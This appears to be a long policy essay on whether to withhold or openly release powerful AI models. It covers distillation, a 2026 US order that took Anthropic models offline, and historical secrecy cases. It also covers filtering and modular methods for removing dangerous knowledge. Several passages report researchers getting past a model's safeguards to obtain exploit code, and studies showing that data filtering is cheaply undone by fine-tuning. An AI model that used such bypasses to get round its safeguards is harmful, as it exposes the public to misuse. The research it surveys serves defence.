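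Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, doesn't require breaking into a developer's systems. In March 2023, a Stanford group fine-tuned a small LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that it had generated with one of OpenAI's models, and got a passable chatbot for less than $600. But *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published two months later by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, found that such copies reproduced the original's style far more than its knowledge. People rated the copies' answers highly, but fact-checking revealed errors. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of much larger efforts, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its accusation doesn't show how much of their progress came from copying.

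A developer can make distillation harder by letting fewer people use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It can also filter out dangerous answers so that nobody can train a copy on them. Neither measure stops competitors from copying the general skill of a model that millions of people use, and a good general model may need only some extra training to become good at hacking.

Competitors can also work out a secret method for themselves, as Diffie and Hellman did. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI kept the training method secret and hid the full reasoning from users, partly to stop competitors from copying it, but anyone could see from the release that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and explained how it had trained the model. OpenAI suspected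 DeepSeek of also training R1 on its models' outputs, so independent work may not be the whole explanation.

The easiest way around a withheld model is to download a competitor's. Whether one is available depends partly on another government's policy. Webster (2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*) notes that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but evidently has not judged the risks of recent models unacceptable. Open releases have brought Chinese companies attention, investment and staff. Webster thinks models' growing hacking abilities could change Beijing's mind. He thinks fear of dissidents is less likely to do so, because the government already watches the domestic internet closely and the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

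### The June 2026 order and the limits of export controls

The US government tested the value of withholding more directly with the June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order, which it received on 12 June, required it to stop any foreign national from using the models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

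Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence agencies would use the models, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in 赵's *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8"意义重大"*. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could produce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

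Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, four days after the order, as Willison (2026) recorded at the time in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. CAISI also gives 16 June for the weights. The common account of an overnight Chinese response is therefore slightly too fast. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, for instance, says that Z.ai released the model only one day after the restriction. The order cannot have prompted the model itself, because some subscribers had been testing it for about two days by then, according to 新智元's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026).

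The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. For those 18 days, the order delayed American companies, foreign hospitals and Anthropic's own engineers. It is harder to say how much it delayed a foreign military agency. GLM-5.2 was weaker at hacking than the closed models. It scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, while the earlier Mythos Preview scored 57% with its outer safeguards off. So an agency that had somehow obtained full use of Mythos 5 would have lost some hacking ability by switching to GLM-5.2. But the reported bypass was in Fable, and if Anthropic's tests are right, it gave access only to abilities that other models already had.

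The order produced one improvement, a new Anthropic filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic could presumably have trained it without switching the models off. The interruption also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that Washington cannot switch off. While the models were still down, *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) described the opening this gave Chinese companies.

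Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). An earlier rule, from January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models while exempting open ones, but in May, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. Exempting published weights made some sense, since a licence requirement does little to restrict a file that anyone can download. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

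Chips are the most obvious chokepoint because they can't be downloaded. The United States has long restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though in January 2026 it began considering some sales of less advanced ones case by case. Commey points out that such controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. They also push China to make its own chips. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 came from a company on an American trade blacklist and ran on Huawei's chips.

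Chip controls may encourage open releases. Webster observes that a company short of chips has trouble serving users while it trains its next model. Publishing the weights lets others supply the hardware to run the model. The controls could therefore delay Chinese models but make them spread more widely after release.

### A model of who has to wait

Commey's model is mainly about delay. In it, when a developer withholds an AI model, sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, find substitutes at a rate of *λ*<sub>S</sub> per year, and ordinary defenders find them at a rate of *λ*<sub>D</sub>. The average wait is 1/*λ* years. Commey's example uses 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 12.6 months on average and defenders about 17. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute in the next month is the same however long it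 has already waited.

When an adversary can obtain a capability by several independent routes, the rates of those routes add up. Suppose that theft would take two years on average, distillation one year, and waiting for a competitor's release five months. The rates are then 0.5, 1 and 2.4 per year, for a total of 3.9, so the average wait is about 3.1 months. Perfect protection against theft would lengthen it only to about 3.5 months. Better security at one company delays an adversary much more when its competitors are also careful, or far behind.

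Restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when *λ*<sub>S</sub> > *λ*<sub>D</sub>. Commey counts later access for less, using a discount rate *ρ*, so that each group's expected time with the capability is

*A* = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*))

With *ρ* = 0.35, this comes to 2.09 discounted years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, an advantage of about two months. The condition is plausible but not certain. A spy agency has more ways to get a model than a small hospital does, but a defender who can legally buy a comparable service may get one sooner than a criminal whom every provider is trying to keep out.

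Even when the condition holds, release may not be the better policy. Publishing the model helps those who would otherwise still lack one. At the same rates, 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute after a year of restriction. If both groups can use the model equally well, release therefore gives more new capability to defenders. But nearly all opportunists, such as petty criminals without the skill or money to find a substitute, might still have none, so they would gain the most from release.

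A developer can instead give selected defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, though Commey's version of this policy ends in public release. The head start succeeds only if the defenders install their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders finish at rate *μ*, adversaries find a substitute at rate *λ*, and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

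*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries do. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes within the window. If defenders need on average two years (*μ* = 0.5) and adversaries three months (*λ* = 4), a one-year window succeeds only about 11% of the time. Extending it forever would hardly help, because defenders would still finish first only one time in nine.

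If defenders were faster, needing two months on average while adversaries needed five, a six-month window would succeed about 70% of the time, and a two-week window, like the one for GLM-5.3, about 20%. These figures are again invented, and the five months only resembles AISI's lag. A particular adversary might steal a model earlier, or might need months after a public release to make one work.

Commey then compares four policies by their total benefits and harms, including misuse by opportunists and the permanent loss of control over published weights. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy comes out best, with Commey's standard input ranges and with wider ones.

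| Policy | Best with standard ranges | Best with wider ranges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access only through the developer's service | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Selected defenders first, public weights later | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Immediate open weights, with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Immediate open weights, with few restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Open weights with safeguards comes out best in 44% of cases, but the inputs are illustrative guesses, and Commey warns that the shares are not probabilities. Widening the input ranges almost removes that policy's lead over controlled access. A high level of opportunistic misuse favours controlled access most. Controlled access comes out best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of Commey's range for such misuse and 38.2% in the highest. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes matters less, although it dominates public arguments about withholding.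 Controlled access comes out best in 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter of that range and 12.9% in the fastest.

The model also leaves out events that affect everyone at once, such as a leak that gives adversaries and defenders the same weights on the same day. To use it for a real decision, a developer would need six quantities that, according to Commey, nobody has measured:

1. how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
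2. how long it takes different kinds of defenders to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them;
3. how long defenders then take to turn access into tested, installed protection;
4. how many attackers could act only because of a public release, and how much harm they would do;
5. how much extra defensive work wider participation produces, and whether a model makes attack or protection cheaper;
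6. how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own machines.

AISI's lag of four to seven months is a rough upper limit on how long adversaries must wait for a public release, but it doesn't measure the delay for those who don't need one.

Some of the missing figures would be fairly easy to collect. Anthropic knows when each Glasswing partner first used Mythos Preview, and the partners know when they installed each repair. Publishing the typical interval would show how many repairs were in place before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Commey argues that without such records, outsiders cannot distinguish a real head start from privileged access that never protected anyone.

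## Can the dangerous part be separated from the rest?

If developers could remove a model's dangerous abilities, they would not have to choose between publishing the model and withholding it. Biologists have looked for a similar separation since the 1970s, first between safe and unsafe experiments and later between a paper's findings and its methods.

### Containment at Asilomar

In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They had to decide how to end the pause on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The fear was that a laboratory bacterium carrying, for example, a gene from a tumour virus might escape and infect people.

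The participants sorted experiments by estimated hazard and matched each class to a level of containment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few kinds of experiment, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens, would have to wait, and the rest could resume. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American work, made the scheme a condition of its grants. It began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, as experience suggested the risk was lower than people had feared.

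Nobody had to keep a paper secret, because the danger was an accident with an organism, and reading about an experiment did not give anyone the organism. It also helped that few laboratories could do the work and that many of them depended on the same funder.

Critics thought the meeting had left out too much. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, later acknowledged that they had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at its universities for several months while a panel of residents examined them.

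Publishing a model's weights is like mailing out a bacterium along with the paper that describes it. Physical containment of an AI model means keeping its weights private. The equivalent of biological containment would be building a model without dangerous knowledge, which would do little harm if it got out.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists had to face the risk of deliberate misuse in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Two groups investigated whether it could. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam altered an H5N1 virus and let it adapt in ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined part of an H5N1 virus with the strain behind the 2009 pandemic. Both produced viruses that spread between ferrets through the air.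 NIH had helped pay for the work, partly so that health officials would know which mutations to watch for in birds.

Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September, before either paper was published. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government but can't force journals to withhold anything, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *Science* and *Nature* were willing to consider leaving those details out if officials found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them.

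Officials did not find a workable way to share the details only with selected people. Somebody would have had to choose the recipients, who worked in many countries, and then stop them all from passing the details on. American export rules exempt published research but could apply to details shared only with selected foreigners. Indonesia, where Fouchier's original virus came from, and other countries that supplied samples also expected to benefit from the results. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that nobody could set up a workable system quickly, and that full publication after a delay would be better than partial publication. By then 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, which ended up lasting a year.

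At the end of March the board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It now thought the papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the details could help officials monitor the virus. Fouchier had also made clearer that ferrets did not die after catching his virus through the air. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in full in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he had obtained a Dutch export licence for it.

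By the time the board read the papers, redaction could not achieve much. Reviewers and colleagues had seen the details, and anyone who followed the news knew that a few changes could let the virus spread between mammals. In Bostrom's terms, the hazardous idea was already public, and only the data could still be withheld. Defenders wanted the same data because they needed to know which mutations to look for.

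Redaction is easier when defenders do not need the missing details. In 2022, researchers at a small drug company reported that an AI model had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours, including a known nerve agent, but they withheld the specifics. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) cites the case as an example of careful editing before publication. The warning was useful without the molecules, so there was no need for an international list of approved readers.

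American officials concluded from the bird flu case that they should review such work before it began. In October 2014 the government stopped funding experiments likely to make the respiratory viruses that cause flu, SARS or MERS more harmful or contagious. It resumed funding them in December 2017, with a special review before each grant, and issued a broader policy in 2024.

Policy in 2026 is still based on an executive order that President Trump signed on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready. The term roughly means work that could seriously harm society by making a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat. The order also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and allowed violators to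 be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a new one. Dangerous research is hard to define because ordinary work on vaccines and drugs often changes how a virus behaves. A broad definition stops useful research, and a narrow one may miss dangers that nobody expected.

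### High walls around narrow areas

Physicists and engineers had argued about where to draw a similar line during the Cold War. In August 1982, researchers withdrew more than a hundred unclassified papers from an engineering conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected. The next month a National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by the physicist Dale Corson, reported on whether the Soviet Union was getting technology from open science. It found that a lot of technology was reaching the Soviets, but that very little of it came from universities or scientific publications. The panel recommended strict secrecy for a few narrow areas and openness for almost everything else. It said the government might restrict unclassified research in a small grey area, but only if four conditions were all met.

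In 1985, President Reagan's directive NSDD-189 adopted the general principle that fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that the government should classify the work where national security required control. Fundamental research here means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to proprietary research and product development. The directive helps explain why the bird flu board could only make a request, since the research was unclassified and the government had no established way to restrict part of it.

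The Corson panel's four conditions give different answers for AI methods and for finished models. The answers in this table are a rough judgement.

| Condition for restricting research | A general training method | Weights of a model unusually good at hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The field is moving fast, with little time between science and use | Yes | Yes |
| The work has direct military uses, or is production know-how with both civilian and military uses | Arguable, since it serves almost every use | Yes |
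| An adversary would gain a significant military benefit soon | Only with enough chips and data to apply it | Yes, unless it already has something similar |
| No other source exists, or the others guard the work equally well | Seldom for long | Perhaps for a few months |

The transformer is an example of the first kind. Google's researchers developed it to translate text, and it now underlies models that write poems, design proteins and break into computers. A censor in 2017 could not have pointed to a particular danger, and classifying the transformer would have restricted access to most of the field.

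The weights of a leading model come closer to meeting the conditions, but only until another developer publishes a comparable model. NSDD-189 does not stop a company from keeping its weights secret, because product development does not count as fundamental research. The directive limits what the government may restrict and leaves private laboratories free to decide what to publish.

Righetti and Boulanin suggest another way to identify dangerous research, by how much work it would take to misuse the result. Misusing a theoretical paper takes more work than misusing a finished, documented program on the same subject. They also consider the subject itself, since software for flying a drone is easier to turn into a weapon than software for a surgical robot. Ukrainian makers of attack drones now widely use Betaflight, an open-source program for controlling drones. Righetti and Boulanin note that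 bioRxiv and medRxiv, which host early versions of papers in biology and medicine, screen submissions for biosecurity or health risks, while arXiv, where most AI and robotics papers appear, does not.

### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

The bird flu case suggests separating the dangerous part before the work begins. For a language model, that means leaving dangerous text out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some with text on dangerous biology and some without it.

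Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on relevant biology. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and threw out those it judged dangerous.

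Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of those in the main phase of training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology but showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the sort of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout. Earlier safeguards, added after training, usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the biology knowledge either, though it quickly eroded one of the best earlier safeguards. The difference makes sense if safeguards added after training mostly hide knowledge that the model still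 has, while a filtered model never acquired it.

An attacker can afford far more than 10,000 steps, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter at less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that suitable text could be scarcer than computing power. The harmless stand-in data and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would take more expertise. The need for such material protects against someone who has a graphics chip and no knowledge of biology, but much less against a state laboratory.

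A filtered model can also use information it never learned in training if someone supplies it in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Adding a safeguard after training blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. An attacker could supply the information by connecting a model to a search engine. If the information is that easy to find, however, the attacker could find it without the model, so the model may add little risk. The greater worry would be a model that combines scattered public facts better than the attacker could, an ability that multiple-choice questions about a single abstract do not test.

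Researchers have since found stronger versions of the method. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, as a harmless test of whether a dangerous subject could be separated from a useful one close to it. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects, including biology.

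Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by alternating ordinary training with steps that made their billion-weight model worse at medical text. Bringing it up to the level of an unfiltered model took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. If that factor carried over to the *Deep Ignorance* models, which nobody has shown, the computing power to undo the safeguard would still cost less than $2,000. The need for more text might be a greater obstacle than the cost.

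Another result from October is less encouraging. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) took two of the *Deep Ignorance* models and rescaled some of their weights in a way that should not change any answer. After the same short fine-tuning, the rescaled filtered model scored 8.7 percentage points higher on dangerous biology than the original filtered model. A similar change to the unfiltered model lowered its score by 17.3 points. How fast a model relearns a subject therefore depends on how its weights are arranged as well as on what was left out of its training data. The fine-tuning used a very simple procedure with only 1,172 examples, and a better procedure might be less sensitive to the rescaling. Still, a developer cannot infer from filtered training data that a model will be hard to retrain.

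### Biological models that have never seen a dangerous virus

The dangerous part should be easiest to separate out in specialised biological models. They train on genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, and public databases label most sequences by organism. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

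Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could undo the omission. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses, then measured how well it predicted the sequences of a related species left out of the fine-tuning. After 50 steps, which takes one advanced chip less than an hour, it predicted them about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. The knowledge did not carry over easily to more distant relatives. In one of two tests on a genus (a group of related species) left out of the fine-tuning, even 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

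Wei and colleagues also found that fine-tuning was sometimes unnecessary. A simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses about as well as a model that had trained on viral data. The model had apparently learned enough general biology from other organisms to partly make up for the missing viral data.

Maiwald and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering mainly weakened the models' abilities with viral proteins. Without filtering, the largest model was much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models got 99% of that improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones. A broader filter weakened the viral abilities further, but with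 strongly diminishing returns. At 650 million weights, removing 42 times as many sequences increased the effect by a factor of only 1.6.

Restoring the missing ability to the largest model took at most 20 hours on one H100 chip, or about $80, and less than half a percent as many tokens as the original training. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. But the argument in defense of *Deep Ignorance*, that dangerous text is hard to collect, hardly applies here, because most viral sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. They measured how well the models predicted properties of viral proteins, and building a dangerous virus requires much more than that.

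The researchers withheld only certain parts of their own work. Maiwald and colleagues published the finding that filters are easy to undo but kept back their models and fine-tuning code. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but not the collection of documents that the filter had removed. Releasing that collection would have saved an attacker the work of assembling one.

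### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering produces a single model that lacks the same knowledge for every user. A vaccine laboratory that needs the missing virology would require a second model, which is very expensive to train at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both from one training run. The company AE Studio developed the method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in collaboration with Anthropic.

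GRAM adds a small module to every layer of the model for each dangerous subject. For four subjects, the output of the enlarged part of a layer is

*h*<sub>out</sub> = *E*<sub>1</sub>(*h*) + *m*<sub>2</sub>*E*<sub>2</sub>(*h*) + *m*<sub>3</sub>*E*<sub>3</sub>(*h*) + *m*<sub>4</sub>*E*<sub>4</sub>(*h*) + *m*<sub>5</sub>*E*<sub>5</sub>(*h*)

where *h* is the input, *E*<sub>1</sub> is the general part, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, it uses both the general part and the virology module to make its predictions, but the training program always adjusts the module and adjusts the general weights only some of the time. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module. Deleting the module removes much of that knowledge.

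In the main experiment, a model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the Lisp programming language, which stood in for specialised code. Each module could be switched on or off, giving 16 versions of the model. Switching a module off weakened the model in that subject about as much as leaving the subject out of training, with little effect on general performance. The modules also worked well together, so a developer could give one customer a version with virology and another a version with both virology and nuclear physics.

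GRAM worked better than filtering when labels were missing, as they would be in practice. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, filtering left a model as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. GRAM left one as good as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. Once a module has specialised in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts too.

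Modular training is attractive for open-weight models because a developer could delete the dangerous modules before publishing the rest, and keep the complete model for vetted users. This would combine open weights with structured access. Amodei mentioned modular training in Anthropic's July statement.

So far the evidence supports only cautious optimism. The attacker in the main experiments had about half a million tokens for fine-tuning, roughly 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge. The largest model had 5 billion weights, tiny by current standards. As the models grew, deleting a module set them back further relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues note that bigger models are still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters to an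 attacker. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, no Claude model uses the method and perhaps none ever will. Some abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge to separate cleanly.

### Can hacking skill be cut out?

Hacking is the obvious candidate for such an entangled ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of the training documents. Facts about pathogens fit that description, but a hacker's skills are mostly those of a good programmer, such as reading unfamiliar code, noticing what its author overlooked and trying things until one works. A developer cannot remove all the text that teaches these skills without also removing the programming ability that many customers pay for.

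Mythos Preview seems to confirm this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. OpenAI's attempt to turn gpt-oss into a better hacker suggests the same, since the model failed mostly because of general weaknesses.

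Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, doubts this explanation. He thinks the sudden improvement probably came from reinforcement learning on hacking exercises, which suit this training because a computer can check whether an attack worked. If he is right, a developer could leave out the exercises and get a model that programs well but is worse at hacking. Millidge is inferring this from the test results, while Anthropic knows what it trained on. But Z.ai's training of GLM-5.3 showed that the method he describes does work.

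Anthropic has already tried to separate coding skill from hacking skill. It told ITPro that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" hacking abilities when it trained Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder reported a big improvement in coding, while *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the commentator thezvi, reported that hacking ability stayed close to that of the previous model, Opus 4.6. This is the best sign so far that one skill can improve without the other, although nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap came from the intervention. The next model, Opus 4.8, did somewhat better on most hacking tests when Anthropic ran it without safeguards, but it was still far behind Mythos Preview.

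Moonshot's experience was less encouraging. The company said it had reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still matched Mythos 5 in the British government's tests. It might have scored higher without the reduction.

Studies that try to remove hacking knowledge after training have also had mixed results. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a method that greatly reduced correct answers to questions about offensive hacking, with little effect on general computing questions. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), using one collection of cybersecurity texts to remove the knowledge badly damaged the model's general abilities. Other collections worked better, so the choice of texts may have caused the damage. These studies mostly test whether a model can answer questions, and a model that fails such a test could still find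 a security flaw in a program by reading the code. The same limit applies to GRAM's cybersecurity module, which learned from research papers. Roland and colleagues judged it by how well the model predicted the text of other such papers.

The easiest part of hacking to separate may be the last step, turning a flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and maintainers can usually repair a flaw without exploiting it. A developer could train a model to find and fix flaws but not to exploit them. However, someone with the weights could train it to exploit them later. Because a computer can check whether an attack works, they would not need rare texts, as they would to restore a model's knowledge of pathogens.

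## What does secrecy cost the project itself?

A developer who cannot remove a model's hacking skill can still keep the whole model and the research behind it secret. Secrecy affects insiders as well as outsiders, because insiders lose critics and colleagues along with competitors. The fullest record of these effects comes from nuclear physics, where scientists began keeping secrets before any government asked them to.

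### The physicists censor themselves

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In January 1939 he learned in New York that uranium atoms split when hit by neutrons, which are particles found in atoms. If each split released more than one new neutron, those could split further atoms, and the energy might power a bomb. Szilard wanted to keep Germany from finding out whether this happened. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard raised this with him.

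In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. In February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's group reported in print that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and Fermi had just found the same thing. German troops had meanwhile occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard pressed for secrecy again. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority, and the Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

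Szilard's plan resembled the embargo Linux distributors use. Authors would still send papers to the journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would get copies. Leading British and American physicists agreed, and so did Niels Bohr of Denmark, though he doubted it would work.

Joliot's group refused. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the margins of Columbia's physics department, and they doubted that everyone would keep to it. If others published first, they might lose funding for their work on nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. A misleading press release had also convinced them that the main result was already public in the United States. On 22 April, *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission released between three and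 four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research. Joliot's group had sensible reasons to refuse, but their refusal decided the matter for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

The next attempt at secrecy went better. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could be used to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague persuaded him to agree. In June the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley describing the first step towards making plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors, and within weeks his committee was screening all American papers on fission,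 the splitting of atoms. Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that their authors would get credit.

Secrecy about carbon probably hurt Germany. German physicists measured carbon wrongly later that year, gave up on it, and switched to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. But the secrecy also misled the British, who were allies, into thinking carbon was an unlikely choice.

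Experts can also learn from what is no longer published. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the military, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western physicists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Soviet spies were also reporting on the Western work. The Wilson Center's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, credits both scientists and spies with prompting Stalin to start a small programme around the end of 1942. The missing articles may therefore have made little difference to Soviet policy, but they revealed the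 secret to at least one reader. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing on one subject would be taking the same risk.

### Need to know

In 1942 the US Army took over the atomic bomb program, which became the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. Groves held that people should know only what their jobs required. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how far the Army took this. Employees worked in small teams that could not discuss or inspect each other's work. Managers divided up factory blueprints, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that nobody could guess their purpose. In June 1943 Groves and the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories listed what the two laboratories could tell each other and named the people who could share it.

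Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, told Groves that technical progress required scientists to talk freely across specialities. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, reports that Oppenheimer got his way and held regular meetings where the heads of research divisions shared problems and suggestions. Los Alamos was therefore closed to the outside but fairly open inside, at least for senior scientists. Across the whole project, Wellerstein guesses, perhaps 1% of employees knew they were working on an atomic weapon.

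Oppenheimer's meetings did not satisfy everyone. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that the policy meant trying to "do an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back".

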